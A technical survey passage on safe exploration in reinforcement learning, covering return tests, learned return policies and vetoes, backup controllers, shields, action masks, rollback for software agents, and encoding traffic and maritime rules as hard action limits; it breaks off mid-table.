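To pass the return test, a state must have an action that might bring the robot closer to the known region and cannot take it outside the certified states. The algorithm removes states that fail and repeats the test on the rest, because removing one state can cut off another's way back. In a finite world, a robot that always takes such an action eventually returns with probability 1. The arrival test applies to every square where a move might end, not only the intended one. A ridge crossing with a one-in-ten chance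 of ending in the pit therefore fails, although a δ-safe policy might allow it once.

The main test used a simulated robot on eight maps with hazards such as craters. The robot moved in the commanded direction only 35 per cent of the time and otherwise slid off diagonally. Shinde and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that plans as if the outcome of every move were predictable. They let the earlier method replan whenever the next state in its plan looked unsafe.

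They then extended the method to continuous positions and to a robot arm that must push its way between containers. The containers look identical but weigh between 0.25 and 5 kilograms, and tipping one by more than 18 degrees counts as unsafe. The arm nudges each container to learn how it reacts. Its Gaussian process uses the arm's position relative to the container, so earlier measurements remain useful after the container moves.

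| Simulated task | Trials | Reached the goal safely | Broke the safety limit | Earlier method: reached / broke limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a grid | 80 | 100% | 0% | 35% / 65% |
| Robot with continuous positions | 425 | 70% | 7% | 42% / 50% |
| Arm among containers | 55 | 76–82% | 0–4% | 36% / 51% |

The two figures for the arm come from different assumptions about how unpredictable its moves are. Under the more pessimistic assumption, the arm had no violations but reached the goal less often. Shinde and colleagues also tried the method on a real arm, with crisp cans weighted with rocks. In two arrangements of the cans, the arm using the method got through without tipping any can too far, while an arm that headed straight for the goal knocked cans over.

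Only the grid version keeps the return test. Shinde and colleagues dropped it for continuous positions because tracking sets of states there takes too much computation, and for containers because a moving container can block a route that was open. In both cases the robot checks that it will be safe where it ends up, but it can get stuck.

### Learning by analogy

SafeMDP is given where each move leads but not which states are dangerous. Roderick and colleagues studied the opposite case in 2020. Outcomes are random, and the learner is told which actions do immediate harm but has to learn where its moves lead. It may therefore take a step that does no immediate harm but makes later harm unavoidable, as when a tightrope walker loses balance. To avoid this, it can learn from similar moves in safer conditions, much as a walker can practise on a wire close to the ground.

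The designer gives the Analogous Safe-state Exploration algorithm a list of analogies. Each one matches the possible outcomes of an action in one state with those of an action in another, and sets a limit Δ on the sum of the differences between their probabilities. Suppose two patches of ice have Δ = 0.02, and practice on the first has shown that the robot slips there 10 per cent of the time. The algorithm can then infer that the robot will slip between 9 and 11 per cent of the time on the second, even if it has never been there.

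The robot may not take an action until it knows every state where it could end up. Practice cannot rule out arbitrarily rare outcomes, so the designer must also supply τ, a minimum probability for any possible outcome. With τ = 0.1, the chance of missing a given possible outcome in 100 attempts is below one in 30,000. The algorithm adds an action to the safe set only after establishing a way back from it. To guarantee that it eventually learns a near-optimal safe policy, Roderick and colleagues also assume that every step of such a return route has a close analogue, with Δ no larger than τ/4, in the region already certified.

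To save time, the learner works out the route it would take if all uncertain moves turned out well, and practises only what it needs to certify that route. In a grid world of islands and a simple platform game, it made far fewer poor moves than other safe methods before settling on a good policy. None of the safe methods entered an unsafe state. Three ordinary exploration methods given the same analogies entered an average of 85, 915 and 5,016 unsafe states in the grid world, and 83, 768 and 542 in the game. The researchers had designed both worlds and knew which analogies held. In the game, a jump from ice is analogous to other jumps from ice but not to jumps from sand. On real ground, someone would have to know to distinguish jumps by surface.

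### Regions that stop growing and certificates that are wrong

A region can stop growing because unsafe states surround it, or because the robot's assumptions are too cautious. The robot often can't tell which. In the worked example, with one-metre squares and a value at the edge of exactly 0.55, the next square could have any value from 0.35 to 0.75. More measurements at the edge won't narrow that range. Smaller squares would narrow it, but they need more computation.

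*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* analyses this limit when each move has a fixed but unknown outcome. A larger region provides more data, which make the model more accurate, and a more accurate model certifies a larger region. The cycle ends at an equilibrium where neither can improve. The paper proves that once a region is as large as the current model allows, it can grow only if data from inside it change the model outside it. This requires some assumption of continuity, without which even perfect knowledge of the region would not let the robot expand it.

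When the region stops growing, the obvious response is to relax the test. Shinde and colleagues tried this with continuous positions, narrowing the intervals by 1 per cent whenever the robot had nowhere left to go, down to a set minimum. The success rate rose from 70 to 88 per cent, but violations also rose, from 7 to 10 per cent.

A wrong smoothness bound is more dangerous because the error can go unnoticed until the robot enters an unsafe state. When Fiedler and colleagues repeated their SafeOpt test with a norm bound that was too low, 1,338 of 10,000 runs included an unsafe trial, although the nominal limit was 1 per cent. They see no practical way to derive such a bound from what engineers know about a real system, and setting it very high can stop exploration altogether.

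They therefore propose certifying states using only L and the largest possible measurement error. A reading of 1.0 that can't be off by more than 0.1 gives the lower bound of 0.9 directly. If both values are correct, the robot never enters an unsafe state, whatever the Gaussian process predicts, because the process only helps choose where to measure. An engineer can at least interpret L as a limit on steepness. But estimating L from data requires safe measurements, and a robot that has measured only the plain around a crater will underestimate L just before it reaches the rim.

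In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) estimate the norm so that the designer doesn't have to guess it. They generate many random functions that fit the measurements so far and choose a bound towards the upper end of those functions' norms. They used the method to tune a controller for a real inverted pendulum, a rod that tips over unless the controller keeps it balanced. Their guarantee assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms, so the designer still has to trust that the random functions are as rough as the real one.

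## Learning a return policy by trial and error

Planning a way home and expanding a certified region both require knowing in advance either where moves lead or how quickly danger can increase from one place to the next. Sometimes neither is known. For example, a robot arm that pushes a puck around a table can't easily predict how the puck will slide, but it can learn by practice to push the puck back to its starting place, just as it learns to push it to a target. Until it has learned, it will sometimes knock the puck out of reach, and a person will have to fetch it.

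In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach and colleagues turned this idea into a method with two neural-network policies. The task policy is trained on the usual reward. The return policy is rewarded for being in a state like the home state, for example when the puck is near its starting place or a walking robot is standing upright. The two policies take turns controlling the machine, and each can learn from everything that happens under either one's control.

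### How the return policy vetoes actions

Along with the return policy, the program learns an estimate Q(s, a). This is the total discounted return reward to expect if the machine takes action a in state s and the return policy then takes over. If the return policy earns 1 for getting home and 0 otherwise, Q is roughly the probability of getting home. The user sets a threshold, Q_min, and training repeats this cycle:

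1. The task policy proposes an action a in the current state s.
2. If Q(s, a) is below Q_min, the program vetoes the action and hands control to the return policy. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an early abort. Otherwise the machine takes the action, the task policy learns from the result, and the program goes back to step 1 until the attempt runs out of time.
3. The return policy tries to bring the machine home within a set number of steps and learns from each of them.
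4. The program checks where the last N attempts to return ended. If none of them ended in the home state, it asks for a hard reset.

On the five squares, the robot starts with arbitrary estimates. If its estimate for going east from the ridge is 0.5 and Q_min is 0.4, the program allows the move and the robot drops into the pit. After N failed attempts to return, a person lifts it out. A few such failures pull the estimate below 0.4, and the program then blocks the move.

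The robot may also fail to return at first after going south from the ridge, because it does not yet know the way round by the path. Once it finds that route, the estimate rises and the program allows the robot onto the low ground. But if the estimate falls below 0.4 before then, the program vetoes this harmless move too. A high threshold can therefore make a mistaken veto persist, because the robot gets little further practice at returning from the low ground.

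The veto also applies to each action separately, so unlike δ-safety, it doesn't limit the risk that builds up when a robot repeats a slightly dangerous move.

Failing to return N times does not prove that return is impossible, since the return policy may be unskilled. A larger N leads to fewer hard resets, but a robot that really is stuck wastes more time.

A neural network can also give a confident estimate for a state unlike any it has trained on. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore train an *ensemble*, usually of 20 value networks with different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree about familiar states and disagree about new ones. The program can combine their estimates in three ways:

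- The optimistic rule vetoes an action only if every estimate is below the threshold.
- The mean rule vetoes it if the average is below the threshold.
- The pessimistic rule vetoes it if any estimate is below the threshold.

With estimates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and a threshold of 0.4, only the pessimistic rule vetoes the action. At a threshold of 0.6, the mean rule also vetoes it.

### The simulations of 2017

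Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. In a small grid world with inescapable squares, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78 per cent without increasing the number of steps the learner took to solve the task.

On the puck-pushing task, the method reached the same final reward as ordinary training with half the hard resets, though it learned somewhat more slowly. A simulated running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets and ended with a much higher reward, because it spent less time stranded after jumping off. But ordinary training did a hard reset after every attempt, even when nothing had gone wrong, so some of the reduction came from skipping routine resets rather than avoiding accidents. Varying the threshold isolates the effect of the veto better. On the pushing task, a high threshold cut hard resets by a third with nearly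 the same reward. The figures are medians of five runs, excluding any that never solved the task.

On the pushing task, the arm failed to learn and still needed many hard resets when it used a single value network instead of the ensemble. In the grid world, the agent explored efficiently only with the optimistic veto rule, and the other two rules failed at higher thresholds. The choice of rule made little difference in the tasks with continuous movement.

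Practising the return also helped in tasks that posed no danger. In one task, the learner swings a ball on a string into a cup. Without a return policy, it caught the ball once and then kept it in the cup for full reward, so it never learned to catch a hanging ball. In another, the researchers swapped the roles: the task policy pulled a peg out of a hole and the return policy put it back. As the return policy improved, the vetoes came later, so it had to start with the peg farther from the hole. The return policy learned to insert the peg, which a learner that practised only insertion never did.

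Eysenbach and colleagues describe three limits of the method. First, the learner can't avoid a danger until that danger, or a similar one, has forced a hard reset, so the method doesn't suit a machine that would not survive its first fall. Second, it treats all hard resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. They suggest giving each kind of reset its own penalty, but did not test this. Third, the program has to recognise that the machine is back at the start. A real robot has to infer this from cameras and other sensors, whereas a simulator provides every position exactly.

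### Tests on physical robots

Researchers have since tried several ways to restore the scene for real robots. In *Robot-Trains-Robot*, a system described in *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), one robot teaches a humanoid and resets it. In *ENPIRE* (2026), an AI agent restores the scene by calling prepared movement routines. The agent can place the robot just before the hardest part of a task, such as inserting a pin, so that the robot mostly practices that part.

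*Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) measures the burden of such practice on a cheap home-built arm. One policy places a cube in a tray and another takes it out, so each resets the scene for the other. Both policies came from human demonstrations and did not change during the test, so the experiment tests the rule for calling a person, not the learning or the veto.

They compared two rules. Under one, the arm keeps trying as long as it can reach the cube. Under the other, it also asks for help after two failures in a row, like a hard reset with N = 2.

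| | Keep trying | Ask after two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robot time | 30.9 minutes | 20.1 minutes |
| Successful attempts | 79% | 66% |
| Human interventions per success | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Human time per success | 2.3 seconds | 10.4 seconds |

Asking for help saved no robot time. After a failed placement, the next one succeeded 8 times out of 13, about the same rate as placements overall, so there was little to gain from a fresh start. Cubes knocked out of reach, which had nothing to do with the rule, accounted for 7.1 of the 10.4 seconds of difference in human time. With only five sessions, the difference in success rates could be due to chance.

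Returning to the start turned out to mean resetting the arm as well as the cube. The placing policy worked the first time when run on its own but failed all five times in the loop. The cube was back in position, but the arm was not in the pose from which every demonstration had begun. Moving the arm to that pose between attempts solved the problem. *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn without regular resets, examines the same remedy, which needs no human help, and also found that robots learn less from each interaction when people reset the scene less often.

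Telrandhe and Sharma had to make three corrections to how they detected success. From the camera's angle, a cube in the tray could appear to be outside it, and a cube in mid-air could appear to be inside. The arm also blocked the view when it released the cube.

### Backup policies that people supply

A learned return policy is worst at the start of training, when the task policy also makes the most mistakes. If people can supply a competent controller beforehand, it can serve as a backup policy.

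*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version that used a library of such controllers, each with its own set of trigger states. When the learner enters a trigger state, the controller moves it to a safe state. The learner stays safe throughout training if it cannot reach an unsafe state without first entering a trigger state. An automated teacher decides which controller to use at each stage and improves its choices by training one learner after another. Even in a test where the controllers could not guarantee safety, violations during training were about a thousand times rarer than with existing methods.

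### Checking the rescue before it is needed

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a method that learns how the machine moves while a backup policy protects it. The designer must supply a simple linear controller as the backup, along with an *invariant set*, which is a set of states in which the backup can keep the system forever despite any disturbance within known limits.

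They call a state *ε-recoverable* if, with probability at least 1 − ε, the learned policy can take its next action and the backup then brings the system into the invariant set within N steps, without leaving the safe states on the way. If the current state is ε-recoverable, the learned policy acts. Otherwise the backup takes over.

To run this check, the program predicts the next N states with a Gaussian process. Each prediction is a region that should contain the state with high probability. The program uses each region to predict the next, so the regions usually grow. Every region must contain only safe states, and the last must also lie within the invariant set.

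The permitted risks add up over a run. With ε = 0.0001 at each of 1,000 steps, the chance of an accident is at most 0.1. This guarantee holds only if the dynamics are smooth, the model's error estimates are correct, and its predictions are close to a bell curve. The calculation also sizes each region using a one-dimensional bell curve, which makes the region too small when the state has several dimensions. The state of a cart balancing a pole consists of four numbers, so a region meant to miss it once in 100,000 predictions would miss it about once in 900. A miss is not necessarily an accident, but the true risk could be higher than the stated limit.

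In ten simulated tasks, the method had some violations early in training, before the model's error estimates were accurate, but none at the end. Early violations would be a serious drawback on a real machine, which most needs protection at that stage. Safety also reduced reward. In a task that rewards a cart for reaching a target speed while balancing a pole, the method scored 31, while Achiam and colleagues' constrained policy optimization scored 152 and kept 98 per cent of runs safe.

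In the test on a one-legged hopping robot, the program judged no state recoverable under the learned policy, so the backup controlled every step. The robot stood still for the whole run and collected the full reward for staying upright. The results table lists this as perfect safety and a score of 1,000. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that complex machines need better backups with larger invariant sets, and that verifying such sets remains an open problem.

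### When a backup makes things worse

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) aims to make falls as rare as possible, without guaranteeing that none occur. The designer defines a safe region as the states within a chosen distance of an upright pose. When the robot leaves this region, a backup policy trained beforehand takes over until the robot is steady again. The region starts small and grows during training.

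The handovers distort learning. Many algorithms make an action more likely if high rewards followed it, and they assume that the policy in training chose that action. If the backup chose it, the update credits the wrong policy. The usual correction divides by the probability density of the backup's choice, but a backup that always picks the same action in a given state has no such density. Daneshmand and colleagues instead prove that the correct direction of improvement is

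∇J = E[ r · Σ 1(sₜ in region) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where J is the expected reward of the two policies working together, r is the total reward of a run, and π is the task policy. The factor 1(sₜ in region) is 1 when the state is inside the safe region and 0 otherwise. The backup's choices drop out because changing the task policy's parameters cannot change what the backup does in a given state. Their effect on the reward still counts, through r. In addition, the task policy learns to imitate the backup, but only from rescues that succeeded.

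They tested the method on three simulated robots, with ten runs each, against the standard learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) without a backup.

| Simulated robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Falls while training the backup | Reduction, counting the backup's falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 3,899 | 15 | 168 | 21-fold |
| Ant (four legs) | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 | 2-fold |
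| Go1 (four legs) | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 | 2.8-fold |

The headline 255-, 43- and 21-fold reductions exclude the falls needed to train the backup. Including them makes the gains much smaller for a single training run. The full benefit requires reusing the backup for many runs or training it where falls do no harm. Limiting the average number of falls did not solve the problem either. Constrained policy optimization, with a limit of 0.05 falls per attempt on the Go1, ended up at 0.96.

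The Ant's backup was unreliable, and 8.7 per cent of its rescues ended in a fall. Two other ways of learning with the same backup each led to more than 50,000 falls, which was worse than having no backup. SafeExplorer did well here mainly because it imitated only successful rescues.

The clearest warning comes from a fourth robot, a two-legged walker. Daneshmand and colleagues first measured each backup's *catch rate*, the share of 200 nearly lost situations from which it could save the walker. They then trained with each backup, keeping everything else the same.

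| Backup | Average falls in training | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate 97% | 9,634 | 636 |
| None | 37,954 | 848 |
| Catch rate 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
| Catch rate 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

A backup that saved the walker 72 per cent of the time tripled the number of falls and kept it from learning to walk. This is probably because the backup takes over whenever the walker leaves the safe region, including many times when the task policy would have regained balance. Even the good backup reduced the reward by a quarter. The tests cover only three backups on one robot, so they don't show where between 72 and 97 per cent a backup becomes useful.

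### Undo for software agents

Language-model agents that edit files, change databases or send messages face a similar problem. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which a program can always roll back, from the agent's changes to the world, which a program can roll back only in part.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and its working files together at every decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier point, restore both, and continue with a note about what went wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62 to 88 per cent. When only the context was restored, but not the files, success fell to 44 per cent, below the rate without rewinding.

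In one task, an agent repaired a software library and then ran a catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote six test files. An agent that could only continue from there never recreated the originals exactly. Another restarted from scratch 26 times and lost its repairs each time. The agent that could rewind returned to the moment before the mistake, kept the repairs and finished the task.

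The rewind covers only the files in the agent's workspace, so it can't reverse a network request or a change in an outside service. Two systems summarised in *POLAR* (2026) go further by reversing the steps of a failed job. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step in advance, while STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions for a separate undo agent. *POLAR* itself works more like the veto in *Leave no Trace*. It looks for a sequence of steps that would undo a tool call and rejects the call if its reversibility is below a threshold.

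An agent that can complete a task may still fail to recover when something goes wrong. In *UndoBench* (2026), agents completed 84 per cent of test runs without a fault. When the benchmark introduced a fault into the runs they could otherwise complete, they recovered in only 47 per cent. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works and found some form of rollback in only 27.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

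- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
- The agent can write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Deleting a message fails the last condition if someone has already read it. Even an exact restoration can do harm. In their tests, restoring the old version of a file erased what another person had added since, and dropping a database table also removed a new row.

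Researchers sorted 536 tools into five classes of reversibility and placed 115 in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, only 75 of his ratings matched the originals. In recorded runs, requiring approval before the less reversible calls would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace. A rule based only on whether a call reads or writes would have stopped 18. The two rules led to almost the same number of approval requests in harmless runs, 1,904 and 1,895 respectively. Stopping the 11 additional attacks depended on treating a web request as a possible leak, so the advantage may not carry over to other kinds of attack.

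### Choosing the threshold

The right threshold depends on what a hard reset costs. Say the robot can certainly get home from where it is, and the next action would leave it with a probability q of getting home. If the action is worth g minutes of progress and a hard reset costs H minutes, the action pays when g is greater than (1 − q)H, that is, when

q > 1 − g/H

For an action worth one minute and a reset that takes ten, the threshold is 0.9. If a fall means a thousand minutes of repairs, it rises to 0.999. But showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 returns without a failure. When accidents are that serious, a learned estimate is not enough, and the designer needs a tested backup or a fixed rule.

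Q_min must also match the scale of Q. In the continuous tasks of Eysenbach and colleagues, the return policy could earn up to 1 at every step, so Q ranged from 0 to nearly 100, and their default Q_min of 10 did not mean a 10 per cent chance of return. Even with a single reward of 1 for getting home, discounting lowers the estimate for long journeys. At γ = 0.99, a return that is certain to succeed but takes 69 steps has a value of only 0.5. An operator can check the scale by grouping past return attempts by their estimated value and counting how many in each group succeeded.

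The choice of N, the number of retries, also involves a trade-off between robot time and human time. Telrandhe and Sharma propose calling a person only if a fresh start would raise the chance of success enough to justify the interruption. On their robot arm, a success took about 50 seconds of robot time and a requested reset took 8.8 seconds of human time. If both kinds of time are valued equally, a fresh start has to raise the chance of success by about 17 percentage points. When they applied this rule to the logs of their sessions, it never triggered a request for help.

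With a backup policy, the threshold is the distance at which the backup takes over. In the walker experiment, Daneshmand and colleagues found that doubling the threshold's final setting from 0.2 to 0.4 raised the average number of falls from 9,634 to 17,722, and doubling it again to 0.8 raised the average to 29,984. They recommend measuring the backup's catch rate before training begins.

### Signs of a wrong threshold

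| Pattern in the logs | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard resets or falls without a veto or handover beforehand | Threshold too lax, or the trigger misses a kind of danger | Tighten the threshold or change what it measures |
| Many vetoes, and the robot reaches nothing new | Threshold too strict | Lower it, or use a less pessimistic rule |
| Frequent handovers, and many rescues fail | Weak backup | Improve the backup before training further |
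| Backup in control at almost every step | Safe region or invariant set too small | Enlarge it, which may require a better backup |
| Retries succeed as often as fresh attempts | N too low | Allow more retries |
| Returns count as successful, but the next attempt fails | Loose definition of home | Check more of the state |

When the number of vetoes falls, the robot may have learned to stay out of danger, or the estimates may have become too optimistic. Hard resets help distinguish the two because they become rarer only in the first case.

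Daneshmand and colleagues used the first pattern in the table to find a fault in their walker experiment. In 61 per cent of the falls with their original trigger, the backup had never taken over. The trigger combined height and tilt into one distance, and a walker whose legs folded under it hit the ground before that distance reached the limit. Adjusting the radius alone could not fix this without making the backup intervene far too often elsewhere. The good backup produced its large reduction in falls only after they rescaled the two measurements so that each reached 1 at the point of falling.

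Logs from normal training only partly show how much the task policy depends on its backup. The share of steps under the backup's control fell to zero for the HalfCheetah and the Ant but stayed at about 5 per cent for the Go1. To measure the dependence directly, Daneshmand and colleagues switched the backup off in simulation after training. The Go1 lost about 11 per cent of its reward, and the walker's reward fell from 636 to 260, so a robot like the walker needs its backup in service as well as in training.

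## Writing legal and physical rules as hard limits on actions

A car that runs a red light can usually still return to a safe state, so a return policy would not stop it from running the light. People have to supply the traffic rule, and most researchers put such rules in the reward. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that most learning systems for driving have no separate layer that checks traffic rules. Most work on steering ships also relies on the reward, according to *Sim2Sea* (2026).

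When a rule is enforced only through the reward, the learner can break it and make up the loss elsewhere. The training method in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) gives each possible manoeuvre +1 for every applicable rule it satisfies and −1 for every rule it breaks, averages these scores and adds a small bonus for compliance. A manoeuvre that breaks one of five applicable rules scores 0.64, compared with 1.05 for one that satisfies all five. The method then subtracts a penalty for departing from what an expert driver did, so an illegal manoeuvre can score higher than a legal one if it is closer to the expert's.

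To rule out such trades, the designer needs a test that a program can run before each action and a mechanism that blocks any action that fails.

### From a sentence to a test

The designer first has to express the rule in quantities that the machine can measure. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez call a limit explicit if a formula can check it, and implicit if the system is too complex for an exact formula and the program has to learn the check. A speed limit is explicit. A rule that a robot's next push must not tip a container is usually implicit, so it is only as reliable as the learned check.

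Some rules concern the present action, such as a speed limit or a law that bars a tax agency from taking a certain step against a certain taxpayer. A cap on a building's temperature concerns a future reading, so the program also has to predict what the action will do. Other rules concern a sequence of events, such as a duty to turn within two minutes of meeting another ship.

Rules about sequences of events often depend on the past, which the state may not include. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) uses a German motorway rule that requires a safe distance from the car in front. If another car cuts in and shortens the gap, the driver has a set time to restore it, so the same gap can be legal one second after the cut-in and illegal ten seconds later. The state therefore needs a timer that starts at each cut-in. For a no-overtaking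 zone, it needs a marker that switches on at the zone's first sign and off at its last.

Researchers usually write such rules in *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every future step", F means "at some future step", and U means "until". The motorway rule becomes

G( a car is ahead in the same lane, and it has not just cut in → the distance is safe )

A program can translate many such formulas into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks the relevant history. Adding the automaton's current condition to the learner's state makes the present state enough, once again, to determine what the rule requires.

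### Forty metres to stop

A car travelling at v m/s that brakes at b m/s² needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At v = 20 and b = 5, that is 400/10 = 40 metres.

Suppose the car is 60 metres from a stationary obstacle, travelling at 20 m/s, and chooses an action once a second. A mask that checks one step ahead forbids only actions that would cause a collision within the next second. It allows the car to hold its speed at 60 metres and again at 40 metres, because the car would still be at least 20 metres from the obstacle a second later. At 20 metres, the mask forbids holding speed but allows full braking. After a second of full braking, the car is 2.5 metres from the obstacle and still travelling at 15 m/s. Every action now leads to a collision, and even if the car keeps braking fully, it hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s.

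A correct mask compares the gap left after the action with the stopping distance at the new speed. Holding speed passes at 60 metres from the obstacle because it leaves exactly the 40 metres needed to stop, but it fails at 40 metres. Full braking at 40 metres passes because it slows the car to 15 m/s with 22.5 metres left, and the stopping distance from 15 m/s is 225/10 = 22.5 metres. The car then keeps braking and stops exactly at the obstacle.

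*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) gives the general condition. An action is allowed if every state it might lead to satisfies the rules and has at least one allowed action. A learner that starts in a state with an allowed action, and takes only allowed actions, therefore always has another one until the run ends. To check the condition, a program can use an invariant set, as with the backup controllers described earlier. It can also predict a sequence of actions and require the last state to lie in a region where the machine can stay safe.

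This depends on the model. If a wet road cuts the car's braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop, and a mask built for 5 m/s² lets it hit the obstacle at almost 9 m/s. A half-second delay before the brakes respond adds another 10 metres. The designer has to assume the weakest braking and the longest delay that can occur, and accept larger gaps than necessary when conditions are better.

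### Action masks

When a policy chooses from a list of actions, the program can test each one, set the probability of the forbidden ones to zero and rescale the rest:

π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Σ φ(s, a′) π(a′ | s)

Here φ is 1 for an action that passes and 0 for one that fails, and the sum runs over all actions. For example, a policy might accelerate with probability 0.5, hold speed with probability 0.3 and brake with probability 0.2. If the mask forbids accelerating, the probabilities of holding speed and braking rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

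The learning updates must use the mask too. Q-learning, for example, estimates an action's value partly from the best action in the next state. Including forbidden actions in that comparison would credit the learner with rewards it can never collect. When the mask applies to both action selection and updates, the learner trains on actions it actually chose and spends no time on forbidden ones.

The mask guarantees compliance if the test is correct. Masking requires a fast way to find most of the allowed actions at every step, because a learner with only one or two verified actions has little to explore. Continuous actions, such as any acceleration between −5 and 5 m/s², are harder to mask because a program can't test them one by one. Krasowski and colleagues shrink the whole range to fit the allowed one. If only −2 to 2 is allowed, a choice of 4 becomes 1.6. Their formula requires both ranges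 to have the same centre, so it works poorly for a rule that forbids accelerating but permits braking.

### Projection onto the nearest allowed action

Projection lets the policy propose any action and executes the closest one that passes the test. Suppose the car is 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s and the policy proposes holding speed. After one second, the car would have 30 metres left but need 40 to stop. The program instead brakes at about 2.3 m/s², the gentlest braking that passes.

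This offers the same guarantee as a mask, provided that an allowed action always exists and the program can find it in time. It also needs a measure of distance between actions, which is simple to define for accelerations but may not exist for a list such as "turn left, stop, call for help".

One common way to find the nearest action uses a *control barrier function*, which limits how fast the machine may approach the edge of the safe region. For many machines, standard software can solve the resulting problem quickly, but finding a suitable function is difficult, especially when obstacles move. Another method searches for a sequence of actions that ends in a region where the machine can stay safe, executes only the first action, and then searches again.

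Projection moves every forbidden action the policy proposes to the edge of the allowed range. This distorts exploration, because the learner tries actions at the edge far more often than those inside it. Projection can also distort the learning updates, because the machine executes an action that the policy did not choose. Handovers to a backup policy can cause the same problem.

Krasowski and colleagues compared these methods on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, and all of them stayed within the safety limits. A cruder method, replacing a forbidden action with any safe one, had the best average performance across five learning algorithms. Adding a reward penalty each time the safety check intervened improved learning further. Both tasks are simple, so the ranking may not hold for a car in traffic.

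### Shields computed from a rule and a model

A *shield* is a filter that a program computes before training, from a temporal-logic rule and a model of the environment. The first provably safe shield for reinforcement learning dates from 2018. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Pranger and Könighofer describe software that builds shields in four steps:

1. The user writes a model that contains only the features relevant to the rule, and a rule such as "never reach an unsafe state within 15 steps".
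2. For every action in every state, the program calculates the risk. This is the probability of breaking the rule if the learner takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible.
3. The user sets a threshold, such as 0.05, and the shield forbids every action with a higher risk.
4. During training, the shield either masks the forbidden actions or replaces them after the policy has chosen.

A shield avoids the error of the one-step braking mask because its calculation covers many future steps. At a threshold of 0, the shield is a hard constraint to the extent that the model is accurate. At higher thresholds, risk can build up over repeated actions, as it can with the veto based on a learned return policy.

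Pranger and Könighofer tested shields in two small grid worlds, with five training runs for each setting. In one, the learner could slip into lava. Shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 led to high rewards early in training and only a few falls, while a learner without a shield kept falling in throughout training. In the other, an opponent tried to catch the learner. With a shield that assumed the opponent would always make the worst move for the learner, the learner soon reached its goal reliably. Without a shield, the learner never learned to avoid capture.

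The masking version needs an algorithm that accepts masks, while the replacement version works with any algorithm but can bias learning, as projection does. Both need a model of the dangers, which the user has to write in a specialised language and link to the learner's observations. The software also has to list every state, which restricts it to small environments. Shields built on backup policies avoid listing states by predicting whether the backup policy could rescue the learner.

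### Rules of the road

Traffic law contains few numbers, so researchers have to add them. Huang and colleagues define a safe distance as one that prevents a collision even if the vehicles ahead stop suddenly. With this definition, researchers can use a braking calculation to work out the safe distance.

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar change for red lights. Its designers first penalised the car for failing to brake within fixed distances of a light, but it did not stop reliably. They then placed an imaginary car at the stopping point, so the learner could treat a red light as ordinary car-following. Both systems still use the rules as rewards, so neither guarantees that the car will obey them.

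A legal rule can also require action long before it applies. Huang and colleagues describe a car overtaking a long truck as it approaches a no-overtaking sign, by which point it must be back in the right-hand lane. A planner that looks two seconds ahead detects no violation until the sign is close, and by then the truck blocks the way back. They added no-overtaking signs to recorded German traffic and trained a network to predict future violations. In one example, the network marked the left lane as undesirable from about 70 metres before the sign, compared with 50 metres for a planner without learning. They report no violation rates, so the gain in compliance is unknown.

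Simplifying a rule changes which actions it forbids. Another of their rules forbids driving faster than the traffic in lanes to the left, with several exceptions. They dropped some of the exceptions because their data contained few of the relevant lane markings and ramps. A car that treated this version as a hard limit could not perform some manoeuvres that the law permits. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, find that most researchers encode only part of a traffic code, such as the motorway rules, because encoding all of it is laborious.

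### Ship collision rules

The international rules for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGS) require a *give-way* vessel to turn clearly out of the way and a *stand-on* vessel to keep its course and speed. But *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes that terms such as "safe distance" have no standard numerical definition. One system it covers uses fuzzy logic to grade how safe a distance is on a scale from 0 to 1, though a hard limit would still need a cut-off on that scale.

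In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) chose a number for each vague term in the traffic rules and enforced the resulting rules with an action mask.

| Idea in the rules | Their definition |
|---|---|
| Risk of collision | The ships would collide within 420 seconds if both kept course and speed |
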